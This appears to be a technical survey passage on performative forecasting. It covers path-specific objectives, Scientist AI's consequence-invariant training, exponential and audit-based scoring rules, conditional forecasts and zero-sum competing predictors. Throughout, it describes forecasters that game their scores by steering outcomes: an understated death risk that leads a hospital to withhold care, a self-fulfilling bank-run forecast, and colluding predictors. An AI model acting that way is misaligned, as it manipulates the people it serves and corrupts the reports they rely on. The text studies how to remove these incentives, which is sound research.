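A developer with a good causal model of the audience can calculate what would have happened without the forecast, instead of hiding the forecast to find out. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a general method for this. The developer draws a diagram of which variables affect which, and marks some of them as delicate. Delicate variables, such as people's political beliefs, are easy to manipulate, and it is hard to say what values they should have. The developer then picks a default action, estimates what the delicate variables would have been under it, and scores the real action as if they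 had taken those values. The real action can therefore earn reward only through paths in the diagram that avoid the delicate variables.

In a toy example, an agent can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific objective holds the person's position at its current value, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, so it responds to changes in the delicate variable but has no incentive to cause them.

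For the crowdfunding website, the delicate variable is the backers' response, and the result depends on the default action:

| Forecast that the backers are assumed to have read | Success rate used for scoring | Forecast after training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% |
| an old forecast of 20% | 44% | 44% |
| another sample from the model being trained | f of the model's average forecast | 60% |
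| the forecast being scored | f(p) | 80% |

The first row reproduces the counterfactual oracle, and the second is a single round of retraining. The third is decoupled approval, which Farquhar and colleagues also treat as a special case of their method. The last row is ordinary training, with the forecast's influence on the outcome left in.

They suggest three ways to estimate the delicate variables. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a default policy that the developer trusts. A less demanding option is to use a rule for how the variables usually change, and the simplest is to hold them at their current values. In every case, the estimate must not depend on the action being scored, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

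Experiments alone generally cannot supply these estimates. The method requires estimating what would happen if an action had its normal effects on everything except the delicate variables, and no real trial produces that combination. Effects within a single time step are an exception. On the website, for example, the developer can measure the unread success rate directly by hiding a random share of forecasts. For longer chains of effects, the developer needs a simulator or further assumptions about causes.

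Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They treated readers' interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to build up its readership. Over 100 runs, all three kinds of estimate slowed the drift in readers' interests. They had little effect on accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

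The drift continued because even random recommendations change readers' interests in this simulation. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate variables are stable, meaning that actions not aimed at them are unlikely to do harm. They add that several earlier methods assume this without saying so. For example, the hidden-answer forecaster has no incentive to raise the success rate of campaigns, but publishing its 50% forecast raises the rate to 56%.

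### Scientist AI and the fixed dataset

Scientist AI, a design from Bengio's research organization LawZero, keeps the consequences of forecasts out of training. Its core is a predictor that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger this design is meant to avoid with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and also predicts the World Cup. The player can be right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game.

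The predictor trains on a fixed dataset. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from some initial beliefs and the data. Bengio and colleagues call the training consequence-invariant, meaning that neither the loss, the update rule, nor the choice among saved versions of the model may favor a predictor because of what its published answers cause. This rules out choosing the version that proved most accurate after release. The developer collects no new outcomes during training, whereas scoring against a hidden answer involves collecting a new outcome that the forecast did not affect.

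The predictor still has to account for the effects of forecasts. Bengio and colleagues treat a published forecast as an intervention, an event that someone brings about from outside. The developer can ask for the probability that a campaign succeeds if the website publishes 50%, and a good predictor gives 56%. If the website publishes 80%, the answer is 68%. The predictor has in effect learned f, but it gains nothing if the website publishes one forecast instead of another. When training involves imagined consequences of a published forecast, the training signal must not flow back through that forecast into the predictor.

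### Who chooses the published forecast?

Once a predictor has learned f, something still has to choose which number to publish. In Scientist AI, the scaffold, which is ordinary program code around the predictor, does this. It looks for a forecast q that the predictor would still output if q were published. In the campaign example, q is 60%. Readers therefore get a forecast that stays accurate after they read it, which hidden-answer scoring could not provide.

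If several forecasts are consistent with their own effects, the scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. For the bank, it would publish 10% rather than 90%. If none is, as with the student, the scaffold can publish the forecast that comes closest.

The scaffold can also withhold the forecast. A guardrail compares the probability of a specified harm with and without publication. Suppose the harm is a bank run, and the chance of one without a forecast is 12%. Publishing 90% would multiply the odds of a run by 66, so any reasonable threshold would block it. Publishing 10% would lower the odds slightly.

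The design does not eliminate influence, since somebody still decides which of several self-fulfilling forecasts comes true. But it moves that decision from the trained network, where it is hard to inspect, to code that people can read and argue about. It can also be misused, for example by a bank's competitor who runs the same predictor with a scaffold that picks the 90% forecast.

### A formal test for favoritism

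Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. The definition uses relabelings of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. A predictor is consequence-invariant if applying any such relabeling to the questions does not change its answers. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats any predictor and its relabeled version alike. They prove that the Bayesian posterior meets the definition.

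In their example, forecasts fully control an outcome. A marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so a predictor could steer the marker to position 5 by forecasting a 75% chance of a step to the right whenever the marker is left of 5 and a 25% chance whenever it is right of 5. No test of accuracy would reveal this. The definition rules it out because swapping left and right changes nothing in the prior, so a predictor that pushes the marker right at position 3 must push it equally hard to the left at position −3, away from the target.

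The same rule permits steering toward position 0, because mirroring leaves that target unchanged. The protection covers only outcomes that have an equally likely alternative. Its strength depends on how many such symmetries the predictor's language can express, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyze. They also acknowledge that the property is hard to test from a model's answers. They suggest a training loss that uses a stop-gradient to keep errors about future consequences from altering beliefs about the past, but they have not shown that it satisfies the formal definition.

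### Assumptions and criticism

The main safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar loss, times the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training has no signal that points toward them. They have not measured either number or proved that it is small.

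That argument fits a plot that needs thousands of false safety judgments better than a self-fulfilling forecast. A single forecast of 90% is enough to start a bank run, and that forecast is not an error. Protection against such harms comes from the scaffold's choice and the guardrail, not the theorem.

Bengio and colleagues also note that their theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or several predictors that interact. They claim accuracy only with enough data and computing power. They list requirements for the step that sorts raw text into established facts and mere claims, but do not have a finished algorithm for it.

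*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on an earlier account of the design, argues that a system cannot learn causes from passive data, since a correlation has many possible explanations. It adds that a purely predictive system could answer a question about curing cancer with a plan that includes building an agent. One commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to make, such as that causes usually precede their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The essayist answered that such a system would only index what humans already know.

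The first objection matters a great deal for performative forecasts. Suppose old records show that 40% of campaigns succeeded after a forecast of 40%, and 70% after a forecast of 70%. The records would look like this if the forecasts were accurate and had no influence, but also if backers made every forecast come true. To learn f, the predictor needs forecasts that varied for reasons unrelated to the campaigns. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. Hiding a random 1% of real forecasts would also help, because it would show how campaigns do with and without a visible forecast.

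Wiblin reports that critics also think the approach may prove less sound in practice than on paper, and that it could arrive too late to matter because leading AI systems are advancing so quickly. Bengio answered that the stakes justify trying it without a guarantee that it will work.

### When later observations enter the next dataset

A fixed dataset goes out of date, so Bengio and colleagues allow the results of published forecasts into a larger dataset for a later training run, where they count as ordinary observations. Although the data are fixed during each run, forecasts from earlier runs help produce the data for later ones.

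The effect of retraining depends on whether the records include the forecast. Suppose the first predictor trains on campaigns from before the website existed, and the website publishes its plain estimate of 50%. Then 56% of the campaigns succeed. If the next dataset lists only these recent outcomes, without the forecasts, the second predictor predicts 56%, and 58.4% succeed. Repeated retraining of this kind leads to 60%. For the bank, it could lead to either self-fulfilling forecast, with no audited choice along the way.

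If each record also includes what the website had published, the next predictor can attribute part of the success to the forecast and keep giving separate answers for the cases where the forecast is read and where it is not. The Scientist AI dataset suits this because it stores statements with their source and date. A published forecast would appear as a claim the website made on a certain day, before the campaign ended.

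Neither kind of record rewards a predictor for its influence, but a company that bases each new predictor on the design with the best live results would reward influence, even if every training run is consequence-invariant. Bengio and colleagues forbid using deployment results to select future predictors, which would require the company to ignore its own track record. The company could instead compare designs only on questions whose forecasts nobody read. It can then still learn which design predicts best, and a design gains nothing from having changed the events it forecast, provided that its published forecasts did not affect the outcomes of those questions.

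## Can a different scoring rule make influence unprofitable?

A developer could change the score so that the best-scoring forecast is also accurate, instead of using a stop-gradient to remove the influence term from the update or counterfactual scoring to remove the influence from the outcomes. With such a score, policy gradients, outer loops and models that search for high-scoring forecasts would all favor accurate forecasts. No strictly proper score achieves this for every response function f, but the choice of score affects how inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be. Oesterheld and colleagues bound this error at about 0.22 times the steepest slope of f under the log score and 0.5 times that slope under the Brier loss.

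### Exponential scores

Let g(p) be the amount by which a success pays more than a failure when the forecast is p. Raising the forecast slightly brings a gain of g(p) f′(p) through influence and a loss of g′(p) (p − f(p)) through inaccuracy. At an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 the two are equal, so

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

Under the Brier loss, g(p) = 2p − 1 and the ratio g/g′ is p − 1/2, which is why the error grows as the forecast moves away from 50%. The exponential score keeps the ratio constant. It pays

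exp(Kp) (1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens, and exp(Kp) (1/K − p) if it does not,

where the developer chooses the constant K. Here g(p) = exp(Kp), so g/g′ = 1/K and the error is the slope of f divided by K. Oesterheld and colleagues use such scores to prove that for a yes-or-no event, a developer who knows a limit on the slope can make the error as small as desired.

In the crowdfunding example, the optimal forecast is 0.6 + 2/(3K). The last column of the table compares how much the same small misstatement worsens the forecaster's expected score when the true probability is 80% and when it is 60%.

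| Score | Optimal forecast | True probability after it | Error | Cost at 80% relative to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 80% | 68% | 12 points | 1 |
| Exponential, K = 10 | 66.7% | 62.7% | 4 points | 7 |
| Exponential, K = 40 | 61.7% | 60.7% | 1 point | about 3,000 |
| Exponential, K = 100 | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.4 points | about 485 million |

With such uneven stakes, a model could learn to forecast well where errors greatly reduce the score and badly everywhere else. Oesterheld and colleagues add that nobody could realistically pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. They also prove that every proper score with the same guarantee has this defect, and that the unevenness grows at least exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. This is because keeping g/g′ small in the formula requires g to grow by a large proportion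 with every step in p, which is exponential growth.

Uneven stakes also create a new incentive when one forecast affects another event. Suppose two rival campaigns have a 60% and an 80% chance of success, and lowering the first forecast by one percentage point raises the second campaign's chance by 0.001 points. With K = 40, a model rewarded for its total score does best by forecasting 0% for the first campaign. This lowers its first score by about 7 × 10⁸ but raises its second by about 5 × 10¹⁰. Under the Brier loss, the same influence would shift the first forecast by only 0.03 points.

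When several forecasts are accurate, the exponential score favors the highest. For the bank with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, the best forecast with K = 40 is about 93%, and a run then follows 92% of the time. If the same score is applied to the probability that the bank survives, the best forecast of a run is about 9%. A developer can therefore choose between the high and low forecasts, but only by deciding in advance which outcome is preferable.

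### Three or more outcomes

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper score gives arbitrarily accurate forecasts once there are three possible outcomes, even if the developer knows how strong the influence is. Suppose a campaign can fail, just reach its target or far exceed it. Each forecast is a point in a triangle with one corner for each outcome. The expected score of an accurate forecast at each point is the height of a curved surface over the triangle. Contour lines connect points of equal height, as on a map.

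With two outcomes, a forecast can only move up or down this surface of expected scores, and the exponential score makes the penalty outweigh the gain. With three outcomes, it can also move along a contour, where the expected score stays the same, for example by misstating how the chance of success divides between two kinds of success. If the public's response to that misstatement shifts the true probabilities toward a higher expected score, the forecaster gains. The penalty is large relative to the gain only where the contour bends sharply.

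A contour that encloses a circle of a certain size must have a fairly straight stretch, because it is at least as long as the circle's circumference but turns through only 360 degrees in total. The proof uses this stretch to construct a response function for which a sideways misstatement scores better than any nearly accurate forecast.

The proof forces only a small error. For weak influence, the error is about 0.013 times the influence's strength, measured as a straight-line distance between lists of probabilities. The theorem rules out a score that makes errors arbitrarily small for three outcomes, but one that keeps them tolerably small could still exist.

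### Scoring the inaccuracy alone

A score based only on inaccuracy would remove the reason to exaggerate, because it would not reward a forecaster for making the event more predictable.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, combines a strictly proper score with audits, whose expected penalty grows as the forecast departs from the truth. In two models of influence, Chan shows that no such penalty, however large, makes the honest forecast optimal unless the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. A small misstatement adds almost nothing to the expected penalty but still brings a definite gain in score. In the crowdfunding example, an audit penalty of (p − 0.6)² lowers the optimal forecast from 80% to 63%, and larger penalties bring it closer to 60% without reaching it.

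Chan proposes paying the expert a fixed amount regardless of the outcome, minus an audit penalty. Honesty is then optimal, but only if the auditor can recognize the true probability. Chan acknowledges this assumption and adds that it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm. The scheme also defines an honest forecast as the event's probability before anyone reads the forecast. In one of the two models, extreme forecasts pull an event's probability toward 50%, so an 80% forecast would pass the audit, but the event would then happen 69% of the time.

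Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, replace the auditor with repeated outcomes. If the website publishes the same forecast p for two similar campaigns with outcomes y₁ and y₂, their estimate of the inaccuracy simplifies to

(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p).

When the two outcomes are independent, this product averages (f(p) − p)². That average is 0.0144 at a forecast of 80% and zero at 60%, so a policy gradient that minimizes it leads to a forecast of 60%. The developer can estimate the average without knowing f. For n campaigns with the same forecast p and a success rate of r, the estimate is (r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

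Two outcomes are enough to set the right incentive, but they give a noisy signal. Distinguishing 80% from 60% at two standard errors takes about 4,300 campaigns per forecast if the website scores them in pairs, and about 260 if it pools them. The method cannot score a forecast of a single election, because there is no second outcome.

All accurate forecasts also get the same score, which can change where training ends. Suppose a newspaper covers many banks like the one in the earlier example. Ordinary gradient descent moves a forecast of 55% down to 10%. If gradient descent instead minimizes only the inaccuracy and accounts for the forecast's influence on the outcome, it moves any forecast between 30% and 77% to the fixed point at 60%, and more than half of those banks then fail.

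### Forecasts for each possible response

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists, as with the school that helps students below a cutoff. Hudson describes a similar case, an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. The best-scoring forecast for these patients is exactly 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering the extra care, so 90% of them die.

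A model could instead give two forecasts, 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Publishing them may change which patients get the care, but it does not change either probability. Boeken and colleagues call such a target forecast-invariant. This happens when the forecast affects the outcome only through variables that the forecast is conditional on. In this example, that variable is whether a patient gets extra care.

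Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which variables can affect which, an accurate conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the variables it conditions on block every path from forecast to outcome. Conditioning on extra care leaves a path open if patients also read their forecasts and lose hope. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast of lunch at each nearby restaurant, and the answers can still influence which dish the professor orders there. Crowdfunding is harder still, because the forecast affects the outcome through the backers' pledges, and conditioning on all the pledges would amount to conditioning on the outcome.

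Even when a forecast cannot affect its target, a model can improve a proper score by influencing the decision, as in Hudson's experiments. If the model reports both risks honestly, patients get extra care and the expected Brier loss is 0.16. If it reports a 95% risk with extra care, the hospital withholds that care and the expected loss falls to 0.09. The false forecast is never compared with an outcome, and the forecast for the care that patients do receive is perfectly accurate.

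Boeken and colleagues show that the tested forecast can be wrong too. Suppose one treatment saves 50% of patients and another saves 90%, but the hospital uses the second only if its forecast success rate is at least 95%. An honest forecast leads to the first treatment and a loss of 0.25. Overstating the second treatment's success rate as 95% leads the hospital to use it and reduces the loss to 0.0925. More generally, their impossibility theorem shows that if nothing limits how decisions depend on forecasts, essentially every informative classical score rewards misstatement for some decision rule, even when the target is forecast-invariant. The theorem also covers decision makers who sometimes choose at random.

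A remedy is possible when the decision rule is known. Suppose the hospital always chooses the care with the higher forecast survival rate. It could reward the model with 1 for each patient who survives and 0 for each who dies. The model then has no reason to steer the hospital toward worse care, but its probabilities may still be wrong, because any two forecasts that favor extra care earn the same reward. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small proper score, weighted by less than the difference in expected utility between any two actions. That difference is 0.7 here, so a weight of 0.5 is small enough. If the added score is one minus the Brier loss, an honest forecast earns 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 1.22, and a forecast that steers patients away from extra care earns at most 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.56. With a weight of 20, steering would again earn more than honesty.

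This score still rewards influence, but only toward outcomes that the decision maker has said are good. Hudson objects that people often cannot specify their preferences so precisely, and that an outcome might change what the decision maker wants or is able to report. An older proposal doesn't require stated preferences. The decision maker chooses every action with some known probability, and the score gives rarer actions proportionally more weight. The hospital would then have to deliberately withhold useful care from some patients.

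The failures above concern forecasters that optimize the score. A developer who treats past outcomes as fixed data and fits conditional forecasts to them has an easier task. Boeken and colleagues prove that one round of retraining gives the correct forecasts if the target is forecast-invariant, every action sometimes occurs, there is enough data, and the model is sufficiently flexible.

### Predictors in competition

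Hudson's joint scoring doesn't require stated utilities or random treatment. Two predictors each forecast what would happen under every action. Once the outcome is known, each receives its own proper score minus the other's, or minus the average of the others' if there are more than two predictors. The scores sum to zero, so if both predictors are honest, each has an expected score of zero whether the outcome was easy or hard to predict.

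The argument also depends on how the hospital handles disagreement between the predictors. In Hudson's main theorem, the hospital goes by the most favorable forecast for each action. Under this rule, it is not an equilibrium for both predictors to falsely report a 95% risk of death with extra care. The hospital would withhold the care and both would score zero, but if one switched to the true 20%, the hospital would give the care and the honest predictor would gain 0.75² ≈ 0.56 at the other's expense.

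Overstating the benefit of a poor treatment fails for a similar reason. If one predictor's inflated forecast leads the hospital to choose that treatment, the other can win by reporting the truth without changing the decision. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the hospital chooses the treatment it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities, and that both predictors forecast that treatment's outcome honestly.

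Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric score can guarantee that influence is unprofitable for a single predictor. A symmetric score treats all outcomes and actions alike, so it contains no information about which outcomes are good. Hudson's uniqueness theorem shows that with several predictors, any symmetric score that provides this guarantee must be zero-sum. If honest predictors scored higher when the hospital chose a predictable action, they would have a reason to steer it toward that action. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers have to build them in.

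The subtraction also partly works for unconditional forecasts. Suppose two predictors forecast the same crowdfunding campaign and the website publishes their average. If one forecasts 60% and the other deviates by d, the deviating predictor's expected score is −0.6d², so both do best at 60%. A more predictable campaign raises both predictors' scores equally, so the gain cancels, as it does for GRPO samples that share an outcome.

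A predictor can still gain by making its rival wrong. If both forecast a 90% chance of a run on the bank and one then switches to 0%, the published average falls to 45% and the chance of a run falls to 41%. The predictor that switched gains 0.06 because its forecast is now closer to the truth than its rival's. Conditional forecasts prevent this when the forecast affects the outcome only through the actions, because a predictor then cannot change the probabilities used to score its rival.

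### What joint scoring assumes

The theorem assumes all predictors know the true probabilities. Hudson leaves the case where predictors have different information as an open theoretical problem. In a toy environment, however, a neural network trained against slightly different versions of its own predictions did learn to predict honestly.

The guarantee also assumes that the decision maker keeps to the rule. A hospital that receives forecasts of 20% and 95% may be unwilling to ignore the worse one. With two predictors, it can average the forecasts and keep the guarantee if its preferences satisfy a standard condition that expected-utility maximizers meet. With three or more, averaging can fail because all of them may understate how good the best action is, and no single predictor can raise the average enough to get that action chosen. The guarantee holds again if groups of predictors can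 cooperate to expose the error.

Other forms of cooperation undermine the method. Two predictors that give the same dishonest forecast both score zero, as they would if both were honest. Colluding cannot raise both scores, but giving the same forecast doesn't lower either one. If the predictors are copies of one model with a goal outside the score, each might give up the 0.56 it could gain by exposing the other's dishonest forecast. The developer must also train each predictor on its own score while treating the other's forecast as fixed, because their total score is always zero and provides no training signal.

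Forecasts for actions that nobody takes remain only loosely constrained. A large error is risky because a rival may be able to get that action chosen and profit from the mistake, but smaller errors can persist. Hudson shows that choosing at random among several acceptable actions makes honesty strictly optimal for those actions without ever requiring a disastrous one. Dividing the actions more finely also leaves less room for influence and adds little work, since repeatedly halving a list of 1,000 actions takes about 10 comparisons.

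### Many small traders

A prediction market dilutes each forecaster's influence instead of subtracting a rival's score. For the market of weighted traders described earlier, Oesterheld and colleagues prove a limit on each trader's error in equilibrium. Under the Brier loss, this limit is the trader's weight times the slope of f times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the crowdfunding example, the error is 0.4 points for ten equally weighted traders, compared with 12 points for a single forecaster. The theorem assumes the traders know f, and it does not prove that an equilibrium exists.

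Real markets often score a trader on how much they improve on another trader's forecast, by subtracting the other trader's score from their own. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that this subtraction does not matter in their game, but it does when forecasts affect the outcome, because a trader's forecast then also changes the other trader's expected score. Two equal traders forecast 60% with the subtraction instead of 65%, and a market without it approaches 60% only as the number of traders grows.

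### What each method requires

| Method | What the developer needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential score | a limit on the slope of f | extremely uneven stakes; no guarantee for three or more outcomes |
| Fixed pay with audits | a way to recognize the true probability | the audited probability may differ from the one after publication |
| Estimated inaccuracy | two or more comparable outcomes per forecast | noisy scores; no use for one-time events |
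| Utility plus a small proper score | separating variables, stated preferences and a known gap between actions | influence toward badly specified goals |
| Zero-sum predictors | separating variables and a suitable decision rule | collusion; errors about actions not taken |
| Market of small traders | many independent traders | a small remaining error; domination by one trader |
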